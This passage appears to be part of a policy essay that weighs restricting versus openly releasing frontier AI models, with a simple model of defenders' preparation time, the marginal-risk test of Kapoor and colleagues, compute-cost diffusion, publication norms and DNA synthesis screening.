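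A simple model shows what a restriction can achieve. A company restricts a capability at month 0 and gives it only to defenders, who need D months to prepare. An open model matches it at month L. Defenders are then exposed for

max(0, D − L)

months, so the restriction buys full preparation only if L is at least D. If the company had released the model to everybody without safeguards at month 0, the exposure would have lasted all D months.

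| Time defenders need (D) | Exposure if L = 4 | Exposure if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

A web browser maker might need three months to find and repair its browser's worst flaws, while a hospital with old equipment might need three years. A restriction of a few months would cover only a small part of the time the hospital needs. Partial preparation still helps somewhat, because defenders can start with the most dangerous flaws.

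Both D and L depend partly on how the company runs the restriction. If it lets more defenders use the model, they can finish sooner, but each new user is another chance for an attacker to get the weights or an account. If the company takes two months to choose and approve the defenders, L has to be at least D + 2. If it sells public access in the meantime, the safeguards have to hold until month L, or the protected period ends early.

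OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The company wants governments to help defenders use this advantage before the ability to attack becomes widespread. The calculations above support this urgency, but they also suggest that funding slow defenders, such as hospitals, may achieve more than another month of restriction.

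OpenAI's first well-known attempt at such a delay came in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Two graduate students published their own version in August, so L was about six months when very few groups were training models of that size. OpenAI released the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

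For biology, D may be measured in years, because defence requires things like vaccine factories and better detection of outbreaks. No plausible L is that long. A restriction can still prevent harm during the months it lasts, and those months matter more if each new generation of models starts with a similar delay. OpenAI and Google are trying to shorten D by giving vetted researchers extra access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, started in May 2026, that helps trusted developers build defences against pandemics. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a similar strategy.

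Vetting users well is hard. Anthropic reported in September that research groups linked to governments of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Those groups already had trained scientists. The controls may work better against novices, who have no institution to vouch for them and less practice at hiding.

### Marginal risk

A release can only be blamed for the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Someone who claims that an open model is dangerous should:

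1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist already;
4. give evidence of the risk that open models add;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked published studies of misuse against these steps and found that most were incomplete. In biology, for example, early studies showed that a chatbot would supply worrying information but did not test whether a search engine would supply it too. The later trials address this gap by including an internet-only group.

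The test does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but they were assessing the models of early 2024, which could do far less than today's. They thought open models had already added considerable risk of faked sexual images of real people, and that the available defences were weak.

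The test works less well when many releases each add a little. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some harmful task, and each of ten new models raises that rate by a tenth of its current value. Every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but after ten releases the rate is 13%, or 2.6 times what it was.

The separate steps would probably go unnoticed. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% would take about 25,000 people in each group, while detecting the whole rise from 5% to 13% would take about 160. Comparing a new model with the previous one is therefore nearly useless here, but comparing it with a baseline from a fixed date is feasible.

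OpenAI and Google define their thresholds against fixed baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. But both consider competitors' models when they decide which safeguards a model needs. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few protections.

OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, though a company could meet the last one by being only slightly more protective than the least protective developer.

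A company acting alone probably cannot solve this. If models released by others have already made the total risk too high, withholding one more model changes little. If every company reasons this way, the total keeps rising. A fixed baseline can reveal the increase, but only a rule that binds all developers can stop it.

### Cheaper training brings in more developers

Open models catch up partly because better chips and methods make training cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before.

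Suppose the cost of a given level of performance halves every year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years, which many more companies could afford. But a company that still spent $100 million would then get a model that would cost $800 million today. The leaders would therefore stay ahead even as everybody else gained access to the level of performance the leaders had earlier.

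Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers that spend the most will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them a chance to warn others and prepare defences. They also think governments should expect those capabilities to become widely available. How much the lead helps depends on the kind of harm. Defenders with a better model can keep finding software flaws before attackers exploit them using an older one. But if an older model can already help someone cause an outbreak, a better model elsewhere does not remove that ability.

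Training a large model takes a team of specialists, no matter how cheap chips become. But once one team publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without training it themselves. If each developer that can train a certain model has a 10% chance of publishing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. A restriction is therefore harder to sustain when more developers can train the model, even if nearly all of them are careful.

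### Whether to publish the research

Developers also decide how much to publish about their methods and the dangers they find. In computer security, researchers commonly report a flaw to the maker and publish it once it is fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether AI research should follow this practice.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side would know without it and what each could do with the information. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found out anyway or lack the skill to use what they read. It helps defenders a great deal if they did not know about the problem and have a practical way to fix it. This is often true of software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that many dangers from AI affect people and institutions, which nobody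 can patch. For example, knowing how convincing faked videos can be does not stop people from believing them.

The form of publication also changes how much skill readers need. An article omits much of its authors' know-how, as laboratories found when they tried to build a TEA laser. Working code includes more of it, and trained weights are a finished product. A developer can therefore publish an idea for other scientists to examine without giving novices anything they can use, at least until somebody turns the idea into a tool.

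### What openness is good for

The case for open models would be strong even if they added some risk, because defenders use them too. A hospital or a bank may be unable to send confidential records to an outside company, but it can run an open model on its own machines. A small software project may not qualify for a restricted programme, yet a flaw in its code can affect thousands of others. An open model can shorten D for such defenders.

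Research also depends on access to weights. For the work on filtered training data, people outside the large companies had to train, alter and inspect whole models. Open models can also help researchers measure uplift. A trial comparing this year's model with last year's requires access to both, and companies often withdraw old models from sale. An open model stays available, so researchers could test new groups of novices with the same version for many years.

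If only a few companies control the best models, they decide which scientists count as trusted, which questions are too dangerous, and which countries may buy access. They can make mistakes, and governments can pressure them. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, and make it less likely that everyone depends on a product with the same faults.

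These benefits are real for nearly all models, which no company rates as dangerous. They are less convincing as reasons to publish the few models that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a slightly weaker open model or vetted access to the strong one would provide much of the same benefit. The strongest remaining reason to publish is to avoid concentrating power, since vetted access leaves the same companies in charge, though independent vetting could reduce that problem. Under Google's framework, the company could publish even a model that reaches a critical level if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but the framework does not explain how it would weigh them.

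### Controls outside the model

Some controls work whichever model a person uses. European governments could restrict dynamite without knowing how many people had read a manual. The closest equivalent in biology is screening orders for custom DNA. Before making a sequence, the supplier compares it with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. AI advice, however good, does not give novices the skill to make DNA, so many would have to order it.

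Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders. The group estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. The remaining 20% matters far more than its size suggests, because a customer who wants to avoid screening can look for a supplier outside the group. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it has a small advantage over its competitors.

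Governments could remove that advantage by requiring every supplier to screen DNA orders. In 2024 the American government published a framework that tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen, and Britain issued voluntary guidance the same year. An American executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework. A condition on research money works well for universities, but it does not bind private buyers without federal grants. A law that covered all suppliers, as well as makers of benchtop DNA synthesis machines, would close that gap.

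AI is also making the screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening software missed some sequences that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing, and arranged for an independent biosecurity organisation to vet anyone who asked for the detailed data. The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions favour publication in this case, because there were few defenders, they could fix much of the problem, and they had the fix before the paper came out.

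Screening covers only one step, and a group with its own specialists might not need to buy that step. Against novices, screening has an advantage over model safeguards because publishing a model's weights can't remove it, and a government that finds a weakness in the screening rules can still change them afterwards.
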